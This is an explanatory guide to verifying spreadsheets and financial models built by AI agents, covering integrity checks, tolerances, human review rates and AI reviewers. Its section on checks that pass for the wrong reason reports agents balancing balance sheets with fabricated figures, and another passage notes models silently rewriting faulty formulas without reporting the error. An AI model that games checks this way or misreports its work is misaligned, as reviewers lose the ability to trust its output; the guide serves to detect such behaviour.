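Grossman and Özlük (2010), in *Spreadsheets Grow Up*, compared FAST, SSRB and the method of Operis, a British firm that builds and audits financial models. They stress that all three methods suit large financial planning models, not spreadsheets in general. They also found that the written documents were not enough to understand a method, so they used training materials and demonstrations too. An agent that has only the text of a standard may miss some of what those documents leave out.

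### Whether standards reduce errors

Nobody seems to have shown by experiment that FAST or ICAEW's guidance reduces errors. Grossman and Özlük found no rigorous independent evaluation of the methods they compared, and *Characteristics of Spreadsheets Developed with the SSMI Methodology* (2017) still describes FAST and SSRB as untested.

Grossman and Özlük nevertheless find the claimed benefits credible, partly because similar practices work in ordinary software. Staff who use FAST and the Operis method also reported that when they rebuilt existing workbooks to their own standards and got different results, the cause was almost always an error in the original. But these staff work for firms that sell the methods, and rebuilding a workbook in any style might expose the same errors.

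The most relevant experiments, in *An Evaluation of a Structured Spreadsheet Development Methodology* (Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight, 2008), tested another method. It separates inputs, workings and outputs and indents each calculation under the result it feeds. Twenty postgraduates built a small profit statement in their own way, then rebuilt it after a lesson on the method. Their errors fell from 3.6 to 1.4 per workbook. Another 22 students who rebuilt the same workbook without the lesson barely improved, from 3.9 to 3.8.

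The researchers also planted 12 errors in a larger workbook. Undergraduates found 32.5% of them in a conventional layout and 71.7% in the structured one. In two further tests with other students, the shares were 23% to 44% and 52% to 78%.

The differences are large, but the researchers were testing their own method, and only the groups with the structured layout got a lesson on how to read it. They report no significance tests. The error counts also include qualitative flaws, so some of the drop could come from fewer typed constants rather than fewer wrong results. The method combines several rules, and the experiments can't show which of them helped.

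Following a recommended modelling practice can make errors harder to find. *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Debugging Performance?* (McKeever and McDaid, 2010) reports an exploratory study in which novices found and corrected fewer formula errors when a workbook used range names heavily. Microsoft and the Spreadsheet Standards Review Board (SSRB) had both recommended range names. Experienced modellers might do better with them.

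Support for most of these rules therefore comes from professional opinion. They are still worth using because they make the checks in earlier sections quicker, whether or not they prevent mistakes.

### The checks to build

FAST's glossary defines a check as a test that fails only when the logic is wrong, and an alert as a test for a business problem, such as a breach of a lender's conditions. A workbook can display many green ticks even if most of its tests are alerts rather than checks of its logic.

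*Self-Checks In Spreadsheets* (Colver, 2010) counted the tests in 11 project finance models. Colver is a director of Operis, which built one of the models. Alerts were the most common type of test. Models from Operis and smaller accountants had one integrity formula for every 3 to 14 calculations, but those from banks and the biggest accounting firms had one for every 200 to 250. The sample is small, and the counts don't show which models had more errors.

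One common check in financial models is that assets equal liabilities plus owners' equity in every period of the balance sheet. If an agent adds a new machine to the assets but omits the loan that paid for it, the two sides differ by the price of the machine.

Opening cash plus the net movement in the cash flow statement must equal the closing cash on the balance sheet. A payment recorded in only one of the two statements makes these figures differ.

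Opening balances must equal the previous period's closing balances. Suppose a company owes 100 and repays 10 a quarter, so it should owe 60 at the end of the year. If the third quarter's opening balance points to the first quarter's closing balance of 90 instead of the second quarter's 80, the year-end balance comes out as 70. Checking each opening balance against the previous closing balance shows a gap of 10 in the third quarter. FAST recommends a standard block of rows, called a corkscrew, that links each opening balance to the previous period's closing balance.

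Totals must agree across and down, which the next example covers. All of these checks compare figures inside the workbook, so they pass even when the agent loaded incomplete data, provided it used that data consistently. Loaded totals must therefore also match the source, such as a ledger report.

Thorne and Collins judge that many of the organisations behind their 121 incidents lacked basic checks of this kind, which they think would have caught missing minus signs, omitted ranges and mistyped dates. They reached this view in hindsight and did not test the checks on the failed workbooks. A check on totals would miss a mistyped date, which only a comparison with the source or a limit on plausible dates would catch.

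The criteria for a professional model in *MBABench-2.0* include a separate sense check that compares results such as growth and margins with industry figures. This check can raise doubts about a model even when its totals all agree.

### Checking totals across and down

On the Model sheet, the year's profit in F4 is the year's revenue minus the year's cost. It must also equal the sum of the four quarterly profits, so the check is `=F4-SUM(B4:E4)`. The table shows the difference for several versions of the file.

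| Version of the file | F4 | Sum of B4 to E4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 172.405 | 172.405 | 0 |
| F2 stops at D2 | 56.6425 | 172.405 | 115.7625 |
| C4 adds cost to revenue | 172.405 | 298.405 | 126 |
| E3 uses the third quarter's revenue | 175.7125 | 175.7125 | 0 |
| E2 pasted as 115.7625 | 172.405 | 172.405 | 0 |
| E2 pasted, growth raised to 8% | 176.161 | 176.161 | 0 |

The size of a gap often helps identify its cause. The gap of 115.7625 is the fourth quarter's revenue, which F2 leaves out. The gap of 126 is twice the second quarter's cost of 63, because adding a figure instead of subtracting it changes the result by twice that figure.

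The pasted number in E2 produces no difference in the check, even at 8% growth, because both sides of the comparison use the same wrong fourth-quarter figure. The fault in E3 goes undetected for the same reason.

Catching those faults takes a check that reaches the answer by another route. The year's cost should equal the cost ratio times the year's revenue, and with the fault in E3 the two differ by 3.3075. For revenue, the formula for compound growth gives the year's total from only the opening revenue *R* and the growth rate *g*:

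*R* × ((1 + *g*)⁴ − 1) / *g*

With E2 pasted, this agrees with F2 at 5% growth, but at 8% the two differ by 10.2087.

### Tolerances and the summary cell

Excel's arithmetic leaves tiny rounding errors, so two totals that should match may differ by about 0.0000000000001. A check therefore needs a tolerance, the largest gap it will allow. O'Beirne (2009), in *Checks and Controls in spreadsheets*, suggests 0.01, or whatever suits the scale of the figures. If the Model sheet is in millions of dollars, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow gaps of up to $10,000, and 0.000001 would allow only a dollar. A comparison with a published total of $431.0 million needs a tolerance of 0.05 because the source is rounded to one decimal place.

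Suppose an agent pastes the year's cost into F3 as 258.6075 and someone then raises growth to 6%. F4 shows a profit of 178.8541, but the quarterly profits add up to 174.98464, a gap of 3.86946. A check comparing the two would pass if the agent had set the tolerance at 1% of the year's revenue, or about 4.37.

Separate checks are easy to overlook, so both FAST and ICAEW's Code recommend a summary result at the top of the sheet that stays visible as the user scrolls. If cells C2 to C6 of a Checks sheet hold five checks that each return TRUE or FALSE, the summary formula can be `=COUNTIF(C2:C6,TRUE)=5`.

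Requiring five TRUE results catches errors that two common alternatives miss. Adding up the gaps lets a positive gap cancel a negative one, and counting the FALSE results misses a check that returns `#REF!` or that somebody has deleted.

FM magazine's *Crafting the best Excel models* describes a model with 800 checks that feed one overall result. The user can switch off each check, so a summary for such a model should also show how many are off.

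### When a check passes for the wrong reason

Anyone can make a balance sheet balance by adding a figure equal to the gap. If assets are 500, liabilities 320 and equity 160, an agent could add "Other liabilities" of 20, and the check would pass with the original error still in the model.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) had finance experts grade financial models built by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents' balance sheets were "often balanced with implausible, fabricated values", and the agents made no meaningful attempt to check their work, even for basic consistency. The paper says the agents worked from a prompt and a scoring rubric, so they may have known that a balanced sheet would earn marks. Newer agents may do this less.

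If the agent typed in the 20 as a constant, changing an input will usually reopen the gap. If the agent instead wrote a formula that subtracts the other lines from total assets, the check can never fail. Tracing the precedents of each balance sheet line reveals such a formula, because an ordinary liability doesn't depend on total assets.

Some professionals openly use balancing lines, such as O'Beirne's example of defining owners' equity as assets minus liabilities. Colver objects that the balance check then tests nothing, and reports with surprise that some American business schools teach the shortcut. Colver's argument is stronger, since the check is useful only if the builder calculates each side independently.

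When shares must add up to 100%, ICAEW's Code recommends calculating the last share from the others. A check that the total is 100% will then always pass, even with shares of 50%, 40%, 30% and −20%, so it is more useful to check that no share is negative.

A check can also compare a figure with a copy of itself. If an output sheet contains `=Model!F4`, comparing that cell with `Model!F4` shows only that the link works. A "source total" that the agent's script calculated from the rows it loaded will match the workbook even if the script dropped half the file. A check that compares two empty cells will also pass.

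Sometimes a check repeats the original mistake. If an agent's script leaves the fourth quarter out of every total, F4 shows 126.1, and a check against `SUM(B4:D4)` also gives 126.1.

### Asking an agent for checks

Agents do better with specific instructions, according to Schnoor in ICAEW's article, so the request should spell out the checks. For example:

> Add a sheet called Checks. Test that the balance sheet balances, closing cash agrees with the cash flow statement, each opening balance equals the previous period's closing balance, and the year's profit equals the sum of the quarterly profits. Compare total revenue with the ledger total I have typed into Checks!B6. Use the tolerances on the Inputs sheet and don't change them. If a check fails, leave it failing and tell me the gap. Don't add a balancing figure or switch off a check.

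Somebody other than the agent should decide what to test, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably build the same misunderstanding into its checks. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) grades financial models built by 24 agents and sets the checks itself, requiring the balance sheet to balance and the cash flow to agree.

For recurring work, the recipient can keep the check formulas and add them to each file after delivery, so the agent cannot alter them.

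The recipient also has to test the checks. In a copy of the Model sheet, typing 999 over the fourth quarter's profit in E4 should make the check on totals fail. Typing 999 over the revenue in E2 won't, because both sides of the comparison change together.

Under Colver's rule, a reviewer who finds a fault that no check caught first adds a check that detects it, then repairs the fault. For the number pasted into E2, the reviewer adds the compound growth check, raises growth to 8% and sees the gap, then restores the formula in E2 and confirms that the gap closes. The new check stays in the workbook in case a later edit brings the fault back.

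## What human reviewers find, and how to organise the review

After file comparisons, static analysis and integrity checks, a person still has to read the formulas, decide whether a flagged cell is wrong, and notice when the agent has used the wrong method in every column. Researchers have measured how well people do this by giving them workbooks with a known number of seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose.

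### How many planted errors people find

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets with up to two errors in each. The participants knew they were looking for errors, which were simple and conspicuous, but found only about 55% of them. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students searched a one-page spreadsheet for eight errors and found about half. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) took care that his 60 students did not rush. Working alone, they found 63% of eight errors.

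Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, compared 13 professionals who use spreadsheets at work, mostly accountants, with 34 accounting and finance students. Both groups were asked to correct 42 errors planted in a workbook about payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection. Bishop and McDaid adapted the workbook from an experiment by Howe and Simkin with 228 students, whose results are in the last column.

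| Kind of error | Number planted by Bishop and McDaid | Professionals | Students | Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Breach of a stated company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Spelling and other clerical errors | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% | 67% |

(The 67% doesn't fit the four rates above it, which average about 59% with this mix of errors. Howe and Simkin's mix was slightly different, but not by enough to close the gap, so at least one figure in that column is doubtful.)

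Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, counts nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, in which people found an average of 60% of the errors. The rate seems to be similar when the errors aren't planted. In the comparison of people with software described earlier, Aurigemma and Panko used mistakes that students had made naturally, and other students found 56% of them. A recipient who asks one careful colleague to read the whole workbook should therefore expect that colleague to miss about four errors in ten.

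### Which errors people miss

In an earlier paper, Panko gave rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the design of the whole model, such as a missing cost. The rate for slips looks optimistic, since the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study corrected only 68% of data entry errors. The rate for design errors is more worrying for agents' work, because agents often leave things out.

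Errors of the same kind vary a lot in how hard they are to find. In Warren Anderson's test with experienced developers, fewer than 10% of participants found each of the three hardest errors. More than 40% missed even the simplest ones, and nobody found them all.

Professional reviewers made different mistakes on two formulas in Bishop and McDaid's workbook. The first should have given a warning when expenses passed 70,000, but it tested for 7,000, although the sheet stated the right limit. Only five of the 13 professionals corrected it. Nearly all of them looked at the cell exactly twice, and nobody who missed the error the first time caught it the second time. The other formula took its figure from the wrong cell on another sheet. Five professionals corrected it, six noticed a problem but corrected it wrongly, and two missed it. Reviewers who find an error may still fix it wrongly, so a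 repair needs its own check.

*Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) records which cells the participants selected. They looked at formulas more than typed data, and at totals and final results most of all. In a block of copied formulas, they usually checked the first cell, and far fewer checked the others. This saves time, but a reviewer who checks only C2 on the Model sheet will miss the 115.7625 pasted into E2. The shortcut is safe if the formulas match, which can be checked beforehand by comparing them in relative notation.

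People also find more of what they are told to look for. Howe and Simkin warned their students about possible spelling errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in such errors, and most of the professionals thought them irrelevant. But their instructions listed the company's payroll rules, and the professionals corrected 85% of the breaches of those rules.

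### Experience, speed and confidence

The professionals' lead over the students is too large to be chance, and it comes from finding more formula errors and rule breaches. By contrast, Galletta and colleagues found in 1993 that accountants were better at finding accounting errors, but that spreadsheet experts were only faster, not better, at finding formula errors. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the results differ because the participants in the 1993 study had rated their own expertise. Both results favour a reviewer who knows the subject, but neither suggests that an expert will find every error.

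Reading more cells seems to help reviewers correct more errors. Among 44 of Bishop and McDaid's participants, the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Part of that link is automatic, because a reviewer has to select a cell to correct it.

Reading slowly probably helps too. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, collected figures from software inspections, in which programmers read code line by line. In one set, inspectors reading 50 lines an hour found errors in 1.6% of lines, compared with 0.6% for those reading 200 lines an hour. Some of the difference may arise because simple code is faster to read and has fewer errors. In the 1996 spreadsheet experiment, students with a printout found more errors than those at a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only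 the numbers, so having formulas available doesn't mean that people use them well.

Confidence is a poor guide to how thorough a review was. Panko's students were overconfident when they inspected alone. In his 2016 paper, Panko explains that people remember the errors they catch but don't know how many they missed. He also describes an unpublished study in which developers doubted that their spreadsheets could contain errors because they had spent "so much time" testing. When asked whether that meant 20% to 40% of their working time, the developers typically replied that this would be crazy.

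### Altered figures in reports

No experiment appears to have measured how often readers notice a changed figure in a report. The closest evidence comes from proofreading. According to Panko, readers catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form a different word, such as "love" for "live".

A wrong figure is like a typo that forms another real word, because $174.2 million looks as much like a number as $172.4 million does. It is probably harder to notice, since "love" in place of "live" often spoils the sentence and a wrong profit figure doesn't. Reading a report from start to finish is therefore a weak check on its numbers. A better check is to work through a list of the figures, compare each with its source, and recalculate any that depend on others, such as profit from revenue and cost.

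### What a second and third reviewer add

If each reviewer finds 60% of the errors and misses the rest independently of the others, two reviewers together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and three miss 6.4% (0.4³). Real groups find fewer errors than this calculation predicts. Panko's 60 students found an average of 63% when they inspected the spreadsheet alone and 83% when they then met in groups of three, where the formula predicts 95%. Bishop and McDaid combined the individual results of every possible trio of students and got 81%, where the formula predicts 93%.

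The formula fails because some errors are harder to find than others, and different reviewers tend to miss the same ones. For example, half the errors might be easy, with each reviewer finding 90% of them, and half hard, with each finding 30%. The average is still 60%, but extra reviewers help much less.

| Reviewers | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if half are easy and half are hard |
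|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% |

The 17.2% is close to the share of errors that Panko's groups missed. An error that no reviewer would recognise, such as a cost that none of them knows about, stays in the file however many people read it.

Panko's groups found no new errors in their meetings. They only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left an error out of its combined list. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978), 59 professional programmers tested a small program using seven methods. In the most effective methods, two people worked separately and then combined their findings. Two or three people who review alone and merge their lists should therefore do as well as a group that searches together.

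### People checking an agent's work

In the experiments so far, people checked spreadsheets made by other people. Studies with AI systems are newer and smaller. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) observed 15 people analysing data with Microsoft's Bing Chat and found that verification was already a source of frustration.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested whether people check an agent's work better as it happens than afterwards. They built PISTA, an Excel add-in whose agent pauses after each change to the data or formulas. It shows the formula and the cells involved, and the user can correct that step before the agent continues. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one short task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features.

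Participants found an average of 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, or about 34 issues against 28 over 16 sessions. The count with PISTA includes issues that the tool itself pointed out, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% without it. Individual scores varied so much that the margin of error on this three-point gain is roughly 27 points either way, so the study can't show whether PISTA makes the finished spreadsheet more or less accurate.

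Participants who had used PISTA gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, a statistically significant difference. They also said they trusted the result more, although it was no more accurate, and one felt less need to be thorough because of this trust. Sabouri and colleagues see the added trust as well founded because users had watched each step. But if people check less after watching the steps, a silent error in one of them is more likely to go unnoticed.

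Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *TableTalk*, tested another agent that builds a spreadsheet in stages with its user, with 20 participants. Other spreadsheet users were 2.3 times more likely to prefer the results to those from an ordinary agent, but this doesn't show whether the spreadsheets had fewer errors. Participants also spent 112 seconds less (12.6% of the task time) thinking about spreadsheet operations. That helps someone building a sheet, but it could be a warning sign if they would have spent that time checking formulas.

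Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 669 (75%) said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 117 (13%) said they always did. About a quarter described comparing the answer with another source. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they had come to trust the tool, or checking cancelled out the time saved.

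These are self-reports, mostly about using chatbots, so the real rate for workbooks could be quite different. Of the 890 in the survey, 99 said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, a habit particularly unsuited to silent errors. Kelley and colleagues point out that such users may skip the check when every error is hard to spot.

### Running the review

Somebody other than the person who wrote the request should review the file, because people have trouble recognising their own omissions and misunderstandings, and a request can contain both. A requester who forgot to mention break clauses in leases will probably not notice that the answer leaves them out. The usual reason given is broader, that people can't see their own mistakes, but Panko notes that research on proofreading doesn't support it.

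The requester still has to explain the file. Fagan's method of code inspection, developed at IBM in the 1970s, begins with a meeting to explain the program to the inspectors. Panko reports that a spreadsheet experiment confirmed the value of this meeting, especially for complex logic. For an agent's workbook, the requester can use the meeting to hand over the original instruction, the source documents, and a written list of the definitions and rules that apply. The list helps because reviewers are much better at finding breaches of rules they have in front of them.

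The reviewers then work separately. For software, Panko advises reading about 100 lines an hour, or 200 at most, and stopping after one or two hours. Researchers haven't established the right speed for spreadsheets, but 100 distinct formulas an hour is a sensible starting point. At that speed, a workbook with 300 distinct formulas takes each reviewer three one-hour sessions.

Reviewers should check formulas before formatting, because they tire and a neat layout is little evidence that the numbers are right. They should start with the cells that feed the figure someone will act on, which Trace Precedents shows, and then check the other formulas. Panko warns against inspecting only the parts that look risky, because ordinary formulas far outnumber complicated ones and so contain most of the errors. If time runs out, the review report should list the sheets that nobody read.

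Each reviewer lists the errors without changing the file. The team then merges the lists and decides which findings are real. One person makes the corrections and another checks them.

One person should also rebuild the key results from the source documents without looking at the agent's formulas. In the Procter & Gamble model described earlier, a rebuild from the company's own definition would have exposed the wrong debt ratio, which looks believable to anyone who reads only its formula. Panko's 2016 review includes two working spreadsheets that an inspector rebuilt in a financial modelling language, revealing errors in 2.2% and 2.5% of cells. A team inspection of a different spreadsheet found errors in 1.2%.

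A reviewer can realistically read every distinct formula, because most formulas are copies of a few, but not 5,000 typed invoice amounts. For typed data, the reviewer can compare a random sample of rows with the source. If 1% of the rows are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong row. If the reviewer notices only 60% of the wrong rows they see, they need a sample of about 498. These figures assume that errors are scattered, but a script can get every row from one file wrong, so the sample should include rows from each source file. Sampling is a poor way to check the distinct formulas in a model, because a single wrong one can change the answer.

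### Measuring the review with planted errors

To estimate how many errors a review misses, somebody can plant errors in a copy of the workbook before the review starts. If the reviewers find six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, they caught about 60%, so there were probably about 15 real errors and six remain. This estimate is very rough. With only ten planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which puts the total number of real errors between 10 and 34. Combining the results of several reviews narrows the range. If reviewers found 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would be about 50% to 70%.

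Aurigemma and Panko warn that planted errors are extremely difficult to choose well. They have to match real errors in kind, frequency and visibility, and a set of obvious mistakes will make the review look more effective than it is. The best source is a record of errors that agents made in earlier files, such as a range that is too short, a deleted row, a pasted result or a ratio built on the wrong definition. The team should make its corrections in the original file, not in the copy with the planted errors, so that none of those errors reaches a client.

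A second method uses two reviewers who work separately, and needs no planted errors. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer caught two thirds of what the first one found, so the 10 errors are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so about one remains.

This estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. With 100 errors, half easy and half hard as in the earlier illustration, each reviewer would find 60, and 45 of those would be the same. The method would then estimate 80 errors in total. Having found 75 between them, the reviewers would expect five more, but 25 would remain.

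### When checking costs more than doing the work

One respondent to Kelley and colleagues' survey wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI." This is often true for small jobs. The Model sheet, for example, has only four root formulas, and writing them takes about as long as describing them to an agent and checking the result.

Workbooks built by hand need review too, so for larger jobs, the time to review an agent's workbook should be compared with the time to both build and review one by hand. Panko recommends spending 25% to 40% of development time on testing. An advantage of building by hand is that people catch many of their own errors by pausing to check as they work.

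If a skilled person would need 12 hours to build a workbook, and two or three people would need 10 hours in total to review it, the job takes 22 hours by hand. With an agent, it takes perhaps one hour for the request and 10 for the review. If the review shows that the file is beyond repair, the team must also spend the full 22 hours doing the job by hand. The agent saves time on average as long as fewer than half of its files are beyond repair. A firm that never reviewed its own staff's spreadsheets will see the 10 hours of review as extra work, although its old files probably contained errors too.

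A team can shorten the review by requesting only the results that somebody needs, which leaves fewer formulas to read. For a monthly report, the team can review one workbook thoroughly and then have the agent update only its inputs. Each later review is then mostly a file comparison and a check of the new data. If a full review would still take more time than the work is worth, the recipient can rebuild the one or two figures that matter and treat the rest of the file as a draft.

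## Using an AI model as the reviewer

People reviewing alone find about 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet, and a large workbook takes them hours. An AI model can read every distinct formula in minutes, so recipients will be tempted to have it do the review instead. How far they can rely on it depends on how many errors it misses and how many of its warnings are false.

### Small sheets and large workbooks

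Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a set of spreadsheet problems called FLARE. One was a simple profit and loss sheet for a computer chip factory, with 12 seeded errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and ChatGPT-4o mini found two. The average was about eight, or 67%. That is close to the average for people, though they were tested on different sheets. The better models were good at noticing wrong references, but many overlooked a unit price of 50 that should have been 500.

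Results on a sheet like this overstate how well the models find errors, because the sheet is small enough to fit in one prompt and Thorne describes its errors as fairly obvious. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every cell would have scored 12 out of 12.

The models did much worse on another FLARE sheet, which determines what type of triangle three lengths form. Its formulas use named ranges and contain four errors, each worth one point for detection and one for correction. Meta AI did best, with three of the eight points. Several models corrected an error without mentioning it, because they had rewritten the formula. If a reviewer does this to a working file, nobody learns that the error existed or checks what else it affected.

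Published tests can also leak into training data. Thorne says in ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025) that newer models could solve a logic puzzle from an earlier paper but failed on the same kind of puzzle with new names and activities. A model's score on a published test may therefore overstate how well it will check a recipient's own workbook, which will be new to it.

The 100 debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* are closer to a real review. The workbooks average 21 sheets, and the largest has 99. Experts planted one or more errors in each, and the instruction gives neither the kind of error nor its location. Besides the six kinds listed earlier, the errors include double counting, averages over the wrong range, faulty lookups and inconsistent colours. The agents could run code and view formulas and results.

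Claude Opus 4.6 did best, getting 50% of the target cells right, but it fully repaired only 12 of the 100 workbooks. GPT-5.2 fully repaired eight and Gemini 3.1 Pro seven. The table shows the share of target cells each model got right, by kind of error.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 86.6% | 20.3% | 39.9% |
| Faulty lookup | 57.6% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
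| Relative or absolute reference misused | 56.5% | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| Inconsistent colour | 48.5% | 61.9% | 39.4% |
| Mixed units | 45.0% | 31.9% | 20.9% |
| Broken reference between sheets | 43.7% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Double counting | 40.3% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Constant inside a formula | 39.5% | 31.3% | 24.0% |
| Average over the wrong range | 27.3% | 37.7% | 17.9% |
| Error value | 18.4% | 22.3% | 11.0% |

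With ten kinds of error in 100 tasks, each row may rest on only about ten workbooks, so small differences mean little.

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones are probably better at debugging, but the published scores don't show by how much. In June, the official leaderboard from Ma and colleagues had no debugging score later than March. In September, 张 reported a score of 50.86% for the WPS agent, but that covers all task types and equals about 163 of the 321 tasks. If the agent still repaired only 12 debugging workbooks, it would have passed about 151 of the other 221 tasks, compared with about 100 for Claude Opus 4.6. The overall score could therefore have risen this far with no progress in debugging.

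### Finding an error and repairing it

Error values such as `#REF!` have the lowest scores in the table, although they are the only kind of error that nobody has to search for. They are hard to repair because the agent has to work out what the broken formula used to refer to.

One bad repair can leave many cells wrong. On the Model sheet, a `#REF!` error in C2 spreads to 12 of the 14 formula cells. An agent that finds the error but links C2 to the cost ratio instead of the growth rate gets all 12 wrong. A test of target cells would give that agent the same score as an agent that never noticed the error.

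Full repair is also a hard standard to meet when a workbook has several errors. Someone who found 60% of errors and repaired each one perfectly would fully restore only 13% of workbooks with four independent errors (0.6⁴). The best model's 12% therefore doesn't mean that it finds only 12% of errors. But the rate is low enough that a recipient shouldn't ask a model to "fix any errors" and then use the file that comes back. Asking for a list of suspect cells limits the model to finding errors, which is easier than repairing them.

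### Errors in reports and financial statements

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on FinED-Bench, a set of 973 Chinese financial documents such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses. GPT-4o inserted errors into the documents, and 4,123 remained after five finance experts checked them. A reported error counts as correct only if the model quotes the right sentence and names the right type of error.

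GPT-4o had the best overall score. The table sets it beside two second-year finance students, who reviewed a sample of 100 documents.

| Kind of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: warnings correct | Students: errors found | Students: warnings correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as an impossible date or a missing value | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
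| Reasoning, such as figures that contradict each other | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the students in every category, but most of its warnings were wrong. For example, it objected to the year 2025 in a mention of a company's first-quarter report. Some warnings counted as wrong had found a real error but gave it the wrong type. The comparison may favour GPT-4o because it wrote the errors and helped to filter them.

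The main tests took place in May 2025. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, was tested only on a small set of 56 English documents, where it found 50% of the errors and 57% of its warnings were correct. That is fewer than two warnings for each real error it found, compared with about 3.5 for ExceLint, which was tested on spreadsheets rather than reports.

The best combined score for precision and recall fell from 40% on documents of about 2,500 words to 17% on documents of about 50,000 words. Letting the small model Qwen3-14B reason before it answered raised the share of its warnings that were correct from 25% to 51%, and the share of errors it found from 29% to 38%.

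GPT-4o was especially poor at checking sums. It found 22% of the calculation errors, and only 6% of its warnings about calculations were correct. When He and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the planted calculation errors, they had it write out the calculation that the text implied instead of judging the sums. For example, if a company cancels 5.76 million of its 1.411 billion shares and has 1.405 billion left, the model writes `1.411 - 5.76/1000 = 1.405`, which a program can then test exactly.

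An AI reviewer has an easier task when it has the source records. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 financial statements from S&P 500 companies and transactions that should add up to the reported figures. GPT-4 had generated the transactions, because real ones are confidential. Both models marked every faulty statement as incorrect and raised no false alarms on clean ones.

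The perfect score on faulty statements is weak evidence because the published prompt tells the model that its input "will be an incorrect financial statement" and lists the four possible types of error. Some transactions also repeat a line of the statement with its total, which makes matching easy. The absence of false alarms is more encouraging, particularly if the model received the same prompt with the clean statements.

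GPT-4 was much better at detecting errors in financial statements than at correcting them. It identified the right row 74% of the time when a statement had one error and 59% when it had several. It completed the whole audit, including the correct accounting standard and a corrected statement, in only 4% and 3% of cases, respectively. The models tested are now very old, so the gap between detection and correction is more informative than the scores.

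### Can a model check its own work?

Most agents already check their work to some extent. *SpreadsheetBench 2* told every agent to verify its output before submitting it, and Claude Opus 4.6 still failed to repair 88 workbooks. The benchmark doesn't show how many errors the checks caught.

Strong models can recover from errors they notice while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran into an error such as a crashed script during financial modelling tasks, it fixed at least one error in 50% of those tasks and finished with a fully correct workbook in 45%. The weaker MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one in 47% but finished with a fully correct workbook in only 9%. A misread instruction, unlike a crash, gives the model no sign that something is wrong.

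A model is less likely to catch its own misreading when it reviews the file in the same conversation, because its input still contains its earlier reasoning. If it misread 5% as a quarterly growth rate, it will probably check the formulas against that reading and find that they agree. A new conversation removes the earlier reasoning, but the same model may make the same mistake again. This is an inference from how models process a conversation, and the recipient can test it on an old file with a known misreading.

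A vendor's small test suggests how often a repeat attempt helps. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* describes 11 tasks that the company's spreadsheet tool failed running on Claude Opus 4.7. The company reran each task ten times with that model and two others.

| Result over ten attempts | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time | 7 tasks | 9 tasks | 8 tasks |
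| Right less than half the time | 1 task | 2 tasks | 2 tasks |
| Never right | 3 tasks | 0 tasks | 1 task |

Most of the failures were one-off slips, such as a missing dollar sign, so having the same model build the file again and comparing the two versions would often reveal them. But the same model failed three tasks every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved each of those at least once. This favours using a different model as the reviewer, but the evidence is weak because the company chose the tasks because Opus 4.7 had failed them, ran Opus 4.6 at a higher effort setting, and tested fresh attempts rather than reviews.

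The debugging scores are also evidence that the two models together would probably catch more errors than either alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than GPT-5.2 on wrong signs, and GPT-5.2 scored higher on double counting.

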